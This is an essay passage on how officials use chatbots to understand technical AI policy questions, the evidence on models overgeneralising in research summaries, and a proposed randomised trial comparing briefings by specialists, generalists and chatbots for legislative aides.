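A policy aide can now ask a chatbot what a FLOP is instead of calling an expert. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, after a freedom of information request. He had asked it to explain terms including "quantum" and "antimatter". His department employed the AI Security Institute's experts, but a minister may prefer to ask a chatbot basic questions. In September 2025, the US House of Representatives announced that it would give thousands of staff access to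 Microsoft's Copilot. Neither case shows how often officials use chatbots to understand technical questions, or whether they check the answers.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from summaries of research. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models often stated a finding more broadly than the scientists had, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalisations. The same error occurs when an evaluator reports that a model "failed all 50 attempts" and a member of Congress is told that it "can't hack". Today's models are much better than the ones tested, so the rate may have fallen a lot. However, there seems to be no comparable test of how well current models explain AI policy to officials.

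For definitions and arithmetic, a current chatbot is probably as good as most advisers. It is available at any hour, and an aide can ask it follow-up questions without feeling foolish. Knowing which questions to ask is harder. An aide who asks whether a model with a trillion parameters is above Europe's threshold may get a calculation that is arithmetically correct but uses total instead of active parameters, unless the chatbot mentions the distinction itself. The companies that make the chatbots also have a financial interest in many of the bills, which is a reason to want a second source even without suspecting deliberate bias.

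### A trial that would settle more

None of these experiments, and apparently no newer trial, measured whether better technical explanations led policymakers to make better decisions about AI. The AI trial counted clicks and webinar attendance, the congressional trial counted words in bills, and the most relevant test of explanation was about charter schools. The experiments also didn't compare explainers who had working ML skill with those who had only ML literacy, so they can't show how much technical knowledge an adviser needs.

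Toma and Bell asked federal employees what stops them from using evidence. Given a list of ten barriers that included lack of time and money, the employees most often chose uncertainty about how to act on evidence and difficulty interpreting what it implied. A good adviser is supposed to solve both problems, so it would be worth testing whether advisers do.

The trial wouldn't have to be very large. Experimenters could randomly assign legislative aides to a briefing by a technical specialist, a briefing by a generalist, or an hour with a chatbot. Six weeks later, they could give the aides short cases with defensible right answers, such as whether a described model falls under SB 53, or which of two draft bills would address distillation. If 60% of one group and 75% of another answered a case correctly, about 150 aides per group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.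 The three groups would need about 450 aides in total, and Congress alone has 535 members' offices.

Recruiting the aides would be the hard part, since only 13% of the federal employees invited to the experiment on programme values took part. A new Policymakers Lab, which VoxDev describes as a global network of public servants for research on how evidence shapes policy, might make that easier. The experimenters would also need people from both sides of the AI debate to agree on the right answers beforehand. Otherwise the trial would only measure whether the briefers had persuaded the aides of their own views.
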